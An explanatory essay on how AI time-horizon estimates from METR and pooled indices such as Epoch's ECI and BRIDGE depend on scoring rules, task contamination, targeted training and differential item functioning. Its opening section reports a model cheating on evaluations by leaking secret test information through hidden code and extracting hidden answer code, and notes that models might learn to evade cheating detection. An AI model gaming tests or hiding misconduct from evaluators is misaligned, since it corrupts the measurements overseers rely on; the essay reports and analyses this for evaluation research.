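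The rule for scoring cheating runs can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose ten runs on eight-hour tasks include three honest passes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. The success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 3, 8 and 21 hours.

The differences were even larger when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

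| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, the AI model gets no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, and if it counts as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest runs, but it may have cheated mostly when it was stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon this long.

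GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated about 1,200 days after the release of the first GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. The doubling time between the two is 158 days if cheating counts as failure, 117 days if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and less than 99 days if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule therefore affects the estimated rate of progress as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's own horizon, which differs 24-fold depending on the rule. A trend line fitted to many models would move less.

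The effect is not growing steadily, either. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, an AI-generated news item credited to Smith gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating counted as success, a factor of 2.3. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, horizons under the standard rule could rise faster than ability for a while, because some runs that would have failed for cheating would become honest attempts that succeed.

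A low rate of detected cheating is also hard to interpret, because some cheating may go unnoticed and count as a pass. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies like this, they may have learned to evade detection. Their horizons would then rise under the standard rule even if they cheated as often as before.

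## Do leaked tasks and targeted training inflate the trend?

If a task or its solution was in an AI model's training data, the model can pass the task in a way that looks honest to any scorer. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can also train a model on many tasks like those in a test suite without using the suite itself. This targeted training teaches a real skill, but the model's results on the suite then overstate how well it does other work.

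Leaked tasks and targeted training would each make the measured doubling time too short if they helped new AI models more than old ones. Leaked tasks probably do, because a task written a year after GPT-4's release can't have been in GPT-4's training data but may appear many times in the data for a model trained in 2026. Developers also have a motive to train on test items, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, describes as rational for a company whose market value depends on its leaderboard position. The checks so far show little sign that leaked tasks have distorted METR's trend, but targeted training is much harder to rule out.

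### Tasks that favour one group

Examiners have a similar problem when they suspect that a question favours boys over girls. They compare boys and girls of equal ability, because a difference in marks alone could mean that one group is better at the subject. If the question is still easier for one group, it shows differential item functioning (DIF).

In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs discusses a mathematics test taken by 1,500 people. On one question, 28% of males and 16% of females answered correctly, and after matching on total score, the males' odds of answering correctly were still 1.86 times the females'. On another question, males were six percentage points ahead, but the difference was not significant after matching, so only the first question shows differential item functioning.

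To study AI progress, the groups would be newer and older AI models. Newer models do better on almost every task, and that alone is not DIF. A task shows DIF if newer models pass it more often than older models of the same overall ability. The logistic test for this adds two terms to the IRT equation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\cdot(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}) + b\cdot\text{new} + c\cdot(\text{new}\times\text{ability})$$

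Here *new* is 1 for a newer AI model and 0 for an older one. An analyst fits the equation to one task three times, first without the last two terms, then with the *b* term, and then with both. If adding *b* clearly improves the fit, the task shows uniform DIF, which means that newer models have the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability. If adding *c* improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform, which means that the advantage depends on ability and can switch from one group to the other.

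The table shows an invented example of each.

| Ability minus difficulty | Older AI models | Newer models, uniform DIF | Newer models that memorised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 86% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 93% |

Memorising an answer helps weak AI models most, because strong ones would usually have passed anyway. The task also no longer separates strong models from weak ones, since nearly all of them pass. Some evidence suggests that real contamination has these effects. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses web searches and GPT-5 to identify contaminated questions. In an IRT model, those questions had lower difficulty and discrimination than the others.

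The Mantel–Haenszel test is older and doesn't require fitting a curve. It sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups' results within each band.

| Ability band | Newer models (pass / fail) | Older models (pass / fail) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 2.25 |
| Stronger | 8 / 2 | 6 / 4 | 2.67 |

The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

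$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In band *k*, *A* and *B* are the newer models' passes and failures, *C* and *D* are the older models', and *N* is the total. Here *α* is 3.4 / 1.4, or about 2.4, so the odds of passing are about 2.4 times as high for newer models as for older models of similar ability. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35, which gives about −2.1 in this example. It treats results between −1 and 1 as negligible and results beyond 1.5 in either direction as large. The test is weaker at finding non-uniform DIF, because an advantage in one band can cancel a disadvantage in another.

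Neither test can show why a task favours newer models. The models may have seen the solution, practised on similar tasks, or gained a general skill that this task needs more than most do. Briggs therefore treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient evidence of bias. Both tests also fail if every task favours the same group, because the measure of overall ability is then wrong by the same amount.

### A negligible advantage on every task

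A small advantage can noticeably shorten the doubling time if it applies across the whole suite. Suppose that contamination and targeted training give the newest AI model a combined average advantage of 0.3 log-odds, and the oldest model in the series none. The newest model would then pass 57% of the time on a task it would otherwise pass half the time. At a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, this advantage adds half a doubling to the time horizon.

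| Period of the trend | Measured doubling time | Doublings measured | Doubling time without the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 131 days | 2.8 | 160 days |
| Two years | 131 days | 5.6 | 144 days |
| Six years | 196 days | 11.2 | 205 days |

Over two years, a true doubling time of 144 days would appear to be 131 days. A value of 0.3 log-odds is only 0.7 on the ETS scale, so an examiner who checked one task at a time would pass them all.

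Leaked tasks would be unlikely to produce even this much. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks (15%) are public. If only those tasks gave an advantage, it would have to be about 2 log-odds on each, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 88%, for the average across all tasks to reach 0.3. This is approximate, because tasks close to an AI model's horizon affect the estimate more than others. Targeted training can help with private tasks too, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

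If every AI model in the series had the same 0.3 log-odds advantage, that would only be a level shift.

### DIF in tests of language models

No published DIF study appears to cover METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an IRT model to them, but it has no term that distinguishes newer from older AI models. It treats variation specific to each pair of AI model and task as random. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, counts memorisation as this kind of variation. It adds a term *γ* to the Rasch model for each pair of AI model and question, and *γ* is high if the AI model has memorised the question. When a whole group of AI models has a high *γ* on the same question, the question shows DIF.

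Researchers have begun to run such tests on other benchmarks, though mostly to compare developers or languages. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that an AI model should refuse. With the models matched on overall tendency to refuse, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 items and the logistic test flagged 17. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each kind of request, the tests flagged one and two items, respectively.

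Their result suggests that looking for contamination in METR's suite this way could mislead. Suppose newer AI models have improved more at cybersecurity than at other software work. If an analyst matches models on one overall ability, many cybersecurity tasks will show DIF even if none has leaked. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching on cybersecurity ability instead can hide a real advantage on all the cybersecurity tasks, because the advantage raises the ability estimated from those same tasks.

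Differential item functioning (DIF) can be large and common without changing which model ranks higher. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favour particular families of open models, such as Llama or Qwen, in five benchmarks. They then ranked the models again using the half of the items with the least DIF. Only 2.5 to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. But among pairs whose scores had been within one percentage point, 31 to 47% reversed on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25% when half the items were chosen at random. No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks.

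This kind of DIF should hardly affect a trend over several years, because the AI models being compared differ so much in ability. It matters more for claims that a new model has narrowly beaten the last one. Zheng and Yang also looked for what the high-DIF items had in common. They had two language models label 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items with little DIF for 13 content features, without telling the models which items were which. None of the features reliably explained the difference in DIF.

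The largest effects are between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared questions in other languages with their English originals. On average, 48% of the items showed significant DIF on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% did on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. The average change in difficulty was more than one log-odds unit on both. These figures include changes in both directions, so many of the changes may cancel out in a total score. The half-doubling in the example above needs an average change of only 0.3 log-odds units, but in one direction.

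Comparing newer and older AI models is harder than any of these other comparisons, because few old models are as able as the new ones. Of the seven models with published estimates on both TH1 and TH1.1, only Claude Opus 4 has a shorter TH1.1 horizon than a model released before it. An ability band with only new models or only old ones adds nothing to the Mantel–Haenszel ratio. METR could fix this by testing small, cheap models from 2026 that are about as able as the leading models of 2024, but it would need many of them. Stewart and colleagues left out developers with fewer than eight models and weren't sure that even groups of 21 and 11 models were enough.

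### Opus 4.6 and the public tasks

A simpler check for contamination is to use only private tasks. If newer AI models do well because they have seen the public tasks, removing those tasks should shorten their horizons more than older models' horizons.

In the March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated models' time horizons without the public tasks in TH1.1. These are one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR asks people not to train AI models on them. Most 50% horizons changed little, some up and some down, which is not what widespread contamination would cause. Many recent models' 80% horizons fell, which fits contamination better, but those horizons are also more sensitive to a few unusual results.

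Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon was 40% shorter on the private tasks. If GPT-4's horizon is the same on the private tasks, the doubling time between the two models is about 153 days instead of 138. To find the cause of Opus 4.6's shorter horizon, Barry listed the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed at least once.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
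| Local research (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Train a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Write a program that solves contest problems (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average rose from 25% to 97%. At a slope of 0.6, the growth in horizon between the two models predicts a rise to only 40 or 45%. Choosing tasks on which Opus 4.5 had room to improve exaggerates the rise somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between the predicted average and 97%.

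Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR also stores its RE-Bench solutions in compressed files so that web scrapers don't pick them up. Opus 4.6 more likely does well on these tasks because they ask for the best possible score on a technical measure, and it is good at that kind of work generally, including on other optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Barry concluded that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

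That seems right, but the check can't separate the two explanations, because removing the public tasks also removes every RE-Bench task. A fairer test would compare public and private tasks of the same kind. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several cognitive skills, has 615 public and 205 private questions. It puts all of them on one IRT scale and scores each AI model separately on the two sets. No model did systematically better on the public questions.

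*GIM* estimates the difficulty of its questions from the answers of the same models it tests, so contamination that helped every model equally would only make the public questions look easier. This wouldn't affect a trend, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. A bigger limitation is that *GIM* appeared in May 2026, and most of the models it tested had probably finished training before its public questions could reach them. The comparison will be more informative for models released later.

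### The forecast that moved to 2039

In May 2025, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* refitted METR's original trend using only HCAST tasks labelled fully private. This moved the projected date for AI completing month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 if the trend started with GPT-4o.

Megan Kinniment of METR replied that if the results really depended so strongly on privacy, METR would have to rethink its tasks and analysis. But the filter had also removed the easiest tasks, because the contributor was unsure how private SWAA was and left it out. METR's staff had written the SWAA tasks and had not published them. Without SWAA, the trend can't start before 2023, so it covers two years instead of six.

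Thomas Kwa estimated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 increases the error by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Using only a third of the period makes the error in the slope another three times larger, for a total factor of 6.9. When Kwa fitted a line for 2024 and 2025 to the private HCAST tasks alone, the 80% interval for when models would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. An early METR trend had the same problem. It used only HCAST and models released within six months of each other, and its forecast of the time horizon one year ahead ranged from 30 minutes to two years.

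With SWAA and RE-Bench included again, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly eight months on the private tasks. The contributor then added SWAA to the private HCAST tasks, which changed the post's dates from 2039 to mid-2030 for the full trend and from 2032 to mid-2029 for the trend since GPT-4o. The contributor estimated that these dates were still later than those from all tasks, by half a year for the full trend and two years for the shorter one.

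The 2039 date is an error that its author has corrected, so it shouldn't count as evidence of contamination. The remaining differences are in the direction that contamination would cause. Eight months is longer than the original estimate of 6.8 months, and the recent trend changes more than the full one. But with so few private tasks, chance could easily explain both differences. Kwa noted that, at least for private tasks under an hour, it is hard to tell even whether longer ones are harder.

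METR's own labels show why the contributor was worried. Kwa listed them for 91 tasks in the original suite.

| Label | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fully private | 32 |
| Semi-private | 2 |
| Problem public | 22 |
| Solution public | 17 |
| Solution public and easy to memorise | 18 |

That makes 57 tasks with a problem or solution online, about twice the 28 public HCAST tasks Barry counted in the larger TH1.1. METR removed only 15 tasks between the two suites, so the counts probably use different definitions. Barry may have counted only tasks METR itself published, while the labels also cover tasks based on problems that existed elsewhere. If so, some of the "private" tasks in Barry's refit have solutions online, and the refit is a weaker test of contamination than it appears.

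METR cannot rule out leaks of the fully private tasks either. The contributor points out that a task's writer could have reused the idea elsewhere, or a stranger could have published something very similar, without METR finding out. These leaks can only accumulate, so later AI models are at least as exposed as earlier ones.

Benchmarks that keep adding new questions avoid some leakage. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent programming contests, so they can be newer than an AI model's training data. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* notes that scores from different periods are not comparable without test equating. The older AI models in its LiveCodeBench data attempted 713 or 880 problems, and the newer ones attempted 1,055. The older problems, which both groups attempted, are the obvious anchor items for linking the scores, but only the newer models could have memorised them.

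### Fourteen tasks in the range that mattered

Even if a task is kept private, a developer can train on similar ones. In late 2025, a critic of METR's chart pointed out that the leading AI models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of each task. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine learning jobs, and a developer could buy or generate training data for both.

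The critic did not accuse developers of training models specifically to do well on METR's chart. Developers have commercial reasons to train for such work, and OpenAI had said publicly that it did so for its Codex models. But if METR's tasks happen to match what developers train for, the trend may not carry over to other work.

With so few tasks, passing a few more can raise the estimated horizon substantially. If an AI model passes nine of 14 tasks instead of seven, its log-odds on them rise by 0.59, which is about one doubling of the horizon at a slope of 0.6. The effect on METR's estimate would be smaller, because the fit also uses shorter and longer tasks.

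Leaving a skill out of training can also distort the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises. The critic suspected that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, Claude's horizon of about an hour understated its general software skill, and a later model with ordinary cybersecurity training would seem to have improved more than it had.

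In reply, one reader agreed that the recent measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of data and similar trends in other benchmarks, not just from these 14 tasks. The point about six years of data is convincing for the long-run trend. If leaked tasks or targeted training added half a doubling, that would hardly change a trend of 11 doublings, as the table above shows, but it could account for a good part of a recent acceleration.

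The other benchmarks support METR's trend less strongly than they seem to. METR found the closest matches to that trend in mathematics, science and programming, which are also easy to train on, so targeted training could have shortened the doubling times in all of them.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 gives some evidence against the narrowest version of the argument, that developers tuned their AI models to the particular tasks in TH1. If they had, the 2025 models should have done worse on TH1.1, but all five that METR reported on both suites had longer horizons on TH1.1. But the added tasks also came from HCAST, so training on the same kinds of work would have helped with them too.

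Whether such gains count as inflation depends on how the horizon is used. If targeted training makes an AI model better at cybersecurity in general, its horizon for cybersecurity is correct, and so is the doubling time. But it is an error to apply the same figures to kinds of work that the developer did not train for.

METR could look for this in its existing results by sorting its tasks into those that resemble common training material and those that don't. It would then add a term to the success curve that applies only to newer AI models on tasks that resemble training material. A value of 0.3 log-odds would mean that the newest models' horizons on those tasks are half a doubling longer than expected from their results on the rest of the suite. The estimate would be most precise for tasks under an hour. Among the longest tasks, where the newest models' horizons now lie, there may be too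 few that don't resemble training material to allow a comparison.

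## Do indices that pool many benchmarks agree?

Two indices that pool many benchmarks give doubling times of about four and six months, both within the range of METR's own estimates. They are not independent measurements of the doubling time, because both depend on METR's results to convert scores into hours. Pooling does have an advantage, since it is harder to train an AI model for dozens of benchmarks than for one task suite.

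### Joining tests that no model took together

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and fitted one formula to them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

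Here *C* is the ability of AI model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with ability. As before, *σ* turns log-odds into a probability. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

Old and new benchmarks often have no useful overlap. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and OpenAI's o3 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. The models in between link the two benchmarks, as shared pupils link two tests in a common-person design. In this invented example, model R never took the old benchmark.

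| AI model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 3 |

If the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, its scores give P an ability of 1 and Q an ability of 2. On the new benchmark, P's log-odds are −2 and Q's are 0, so one unit of ability adds 2 to the log-odds. The new benchmark therefore has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. R's log-odds on the new benchmark are +2, so R's ability is 3, one unit above Q's.

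An error in the slope would carry over to every later model. If the new benchmark's slope were 1, R would be two units above Q, and progress from Q to R would look twice as fast. The links are weakest for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

### A scale without a unit

As in any IRT model, the scores don't determine where zero is on this scale or how large its units are. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would change the units but not the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale, with GPT-5 at 150. Neither scale is in hours, because both use only benchmark scores and not the time people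 take to answer the questions.

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading AI models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On the index's published scale, Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Later records are above that trend. Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, a rise of 14 points a year would have given about 168, so Fable 5.2 reached 174 roughly five months earlier than expected at that rate.

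A lead of a few points can be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) changed the index's statistical model to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparisons between AI models.

### Leaving benchmarks out

Ho and colleagues tested how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by refitting the index 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also made little difference.

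This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but much weaker evidence against faults that many benchmarks share. If most of the newer benchmarks favour newer AI models, a random selection of them usually will too.

Ho and colleagues also checked for one such fault, training for particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had published its own score on it. They compared nine of these with ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large.

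That result makes large-scale gaming of individual benchmarks less likely. It can't rule out training aimed at broader skills, because training on mathematics or programming would raise scores in both groups. The sorting rule is also rough, since a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

Even if no benchmark is flawed, the index still depends on which ones are included. It uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

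### From ability to minutes

To give the scale a meaning in human terms, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the AI models with known horizons and kept the rest to check the result. The line is equivalent to

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with the horizon *h* in minutes. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to test. At 0.55 units a year, horizons grow by a factor of $e^{3.69 \times 0.55}$, or 7.6, which is a doubling time of 4.1 months. (The paper gives about five months in its main text and about four in a footnote.)

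The number 3.69 comes from METR's horizons. If METR's method had exaggerated growth, making horizons appear to double twice as often, the fitted number would have been twice as large, and the index would have given a doubling time of about two months from the same benchmark scores. The index's 4.1-month doubling time therefore can't confirm METR's. The index does provide evidence that ability has risen fairly steadily on a scale fitted without release dates or human times.

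The R² of 0.85 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both measures rise with release date and would be strongly correlated even if they disagreed about models released at the same time. The table applies the formula to ten AI models that have both a published ability and a horizon on METR's original suite.

| AI model | Release | Ability | Horizon from the index (minutes) | METR's horizon (minutes) | METR ÷ index |
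|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 1.81 | 8 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 1.97 | 15 | 29 | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 1.5 |
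| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 0.8 |

The two measures agree well over the whole period, but less well on models released within weeks of each other. The index ranks o1 slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR ranks o1 clearly behind. The index also ranks o3 far ahead of Claude Opus 4, though METR found them nearly equal.

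All five Claude models did better on METR's tasks than the index predicts, and OpenAI's three reasoning models did worse. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern within the index, where Claude models tended to beat its predictions on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, a test that involves images. METR's suite contains a lot of programming and the index covers a wider range of skills, so Claude gains from METR's choice of tasks.

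This also affects growth rates. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 157 days by the index and 188 days by METR's horizons. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, it is 141 days by the index and 119 days by METR's horizons. So which measure shows faster progress depends on which developer's models are compared.

### Difficulty first, human time afterwards

*BRIDGE*, from a group based at the Mila AI institute in Quebec, works with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its developers combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other sources:

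- SWE-bench Verified, with its real bug reports
- Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems
- MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions
- GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, on which another AI model graded the answers

They had results for 51% of all combinations of AI model and task. A two-parameter IRT model then estimated each task's difficulty and discrimination and each AI model's ability, using no human times. Only afterwards did the developers bring in METR's human times, by fitting a line through METR's tasks:

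$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times \text{difficulty} + \text{intercept}$$

In the fitted line, tasks took humans 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty (R² = 0.81). The line converts any difficulty into minutes, even for a task nobody has timed, and converts an AI model's ability into a 50% horizon. These horizons doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours in late 2025.

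The developers also tested the line on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the time the first human team took to solve the problem. Two leading language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions were considerably less accurate. The comparison left out problems that no AI model had solved, but it is still evidence that METR's relation between human time and difficulty extends to other people's tasks. It doesn't provide a second, independent doubling time, because the minutes again come from METR.

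### Why six months and not four?

For AI models from 2023 on, METR's doubling time was 5.4 months on the original suite and 4.3 months on TH1.1. The figure in *BRIDGE* is longer partly because its series starts earlier. Over METR's full series, which starts earlier still, the doubling time was 6.4 months.

Estimates for the newest AI models are also less reliable. *BRIDGE* has no METR results for any model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it uses other benchmarks to place later models on the scale. Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked highest, has results only on SWE-bench Verified. By the developers' estimates, most of those tasks take people less than an hour, so they provide limited information about a model that can do tasks that take people several hours.

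*BRIDGE* estimates a time horizon of about two hours for the best model, while METR estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same original suite. That difference alone could account for the slower trend. Replacing the 289 minutes with 120 would lengthen METR's doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 172 days to 220.

Part of the gap may come from which variable each fit predicts. *BRIDGE* fits a line that predicts human time from difficulty, whereas METR's success curves predict the chance of success from human time. This difference matters only when tasks scatter around the line. Regression then pulls the predicted times towards the average, so it underestimates times for the hardest tasks and overestimates them for the easiest.

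Because R² is 0.81, swapping the two variables in the regression and inverting the fitted line would make horizons grow 1/0.81 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. This would shorten a doubling time of six months to 4.9 months. The linear linking formula that examiners use, which treats both scales alike, would shorten it to 5.4 months.

The same choice affects the horizons of the newest models. Suppose the average task takes five minutes. A two-hour horizon is then 4.6 doublings above the average, and dividing by 0.81 raises that to 5.7 doublings, which gives a horizon of a little over four hours. This horizon is close to METR's figure for Opus 4.5, although the five-minute average is only an illustration.

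A straight line also can't fit the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, so its estimates for some models in that range will be wrong. Together, these differences in method are large enough that the six-month estimate is not good evidence that progress is slower than METR reports.

The two indices also disagree about which AI model was best in late 2025. *BRIDGE* ranks Opus 4.5 first, while Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. *BRIDGE* suggests that the choice of benchmarks may explain the difference, which is consistent with the Claude models doing relatively well on METR's tasks.

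### Benchmarks built around the models of the day

Growth in both the ECI and METR's horizons appears to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues describe the two findings as consistent, but in August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that they may share the same error, which would make each weaker confirmation of the other.

To separate current AI models, benchmark builders write questions that those models can answer some but not all of. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were especially good at such questions. Adding these benchmarks may have given more weight in the index to the skills in which the newest models had improved most. Progress would then seem to speed up even if its average rate across all skills had not changed.

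Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite similarly combines two different sets of tasks, the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. If a longer task consists of ten steps that must all go right, an AI model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 35% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 60%. A small gain in reliability therefore has a larger effect on HCAST than on SWAA, and progress could seem to speed up as AI models move from SWAA to HCAST tasks.

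The best reply is that the ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope so that steep benchmarks don't exaggerate progress. In the example with models P, Q and R, the new benchmark was twice as steep as the old one, but the formula still estimated R's ability correctly. Steeper benchmarks cause errors only if the formula has the wrong shape or if the skill they test has changed. Lewis accepts that the same pattern would appear if the index had handled the steeper benchmarks correctly, and calls the evidence far from conclusive.

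A change in skill is harder to rule out. It is in effect differential item functioning, with whole benchmarks as the items. The formula gives each AI model only one ability, so it would count the newer models' advantage on reasoning benchmarks as general progress. Epoch AI also found the acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's horizons, but both consist largely of work that reasoning models are good at. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Lewis would expect that result, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

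The argument about METR's suite is weaker. SWAA tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and the first GPT-4 had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023. By 2024, the leading models' horizons were largely past the task lengths where SWAA gives way to HCAST, although the SWAA results still affect their fitted curves.

A direct test would be to refit the index using only benchmarks from before 2024. Lewis didn't try this because the data are already sparse, and removing more could hide a real acceleration as easily as a false one. Strong models also get few questions wrong on old benchmarks.

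### What a change of scale can and can't do

Lewis also objects to inferring any shape of growth from these charts. The ECI rises roughly linearly and METR's horizons rise exponentially, but the logarithm of the horizon is roughly proportional to the index, so both charts show nearly the same thing on different scales. Lewis suggests that human completion times may explain the exponential. If the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in AI ability will appear as exponentially growing horizons.

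Treating hours as a literal measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes by METR's revised estimate, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On this scale, the 426-minute step between the two versions was larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

The ECI's units also depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating them to benchmark scores. On its curve, with a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are both gains of one unit. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first gain is about 1.5 times the second. Both versions fitted the scores about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data don't show which is right. Lewis thinks this choice would change only details of the trend. But if each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine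 little more than the order of the models, because any rescaling that kept the order would fit equally well.

This is a sound objection to the claim that AI *capability* grows exponentially, but it doesn't apply to the claim that horizons double every few months, because hours have a fixed meaning outside the statistical model. Rescaling can't change the date on which AI models first complete half of the eight-hour tasks in a suite.

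Nor can a smooth change of scale remove a sudden change of pace. If *C* is ability and *f* is any smooth increasing function, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(C) = f'(C) \cdot \frac{dC}{dt}$$

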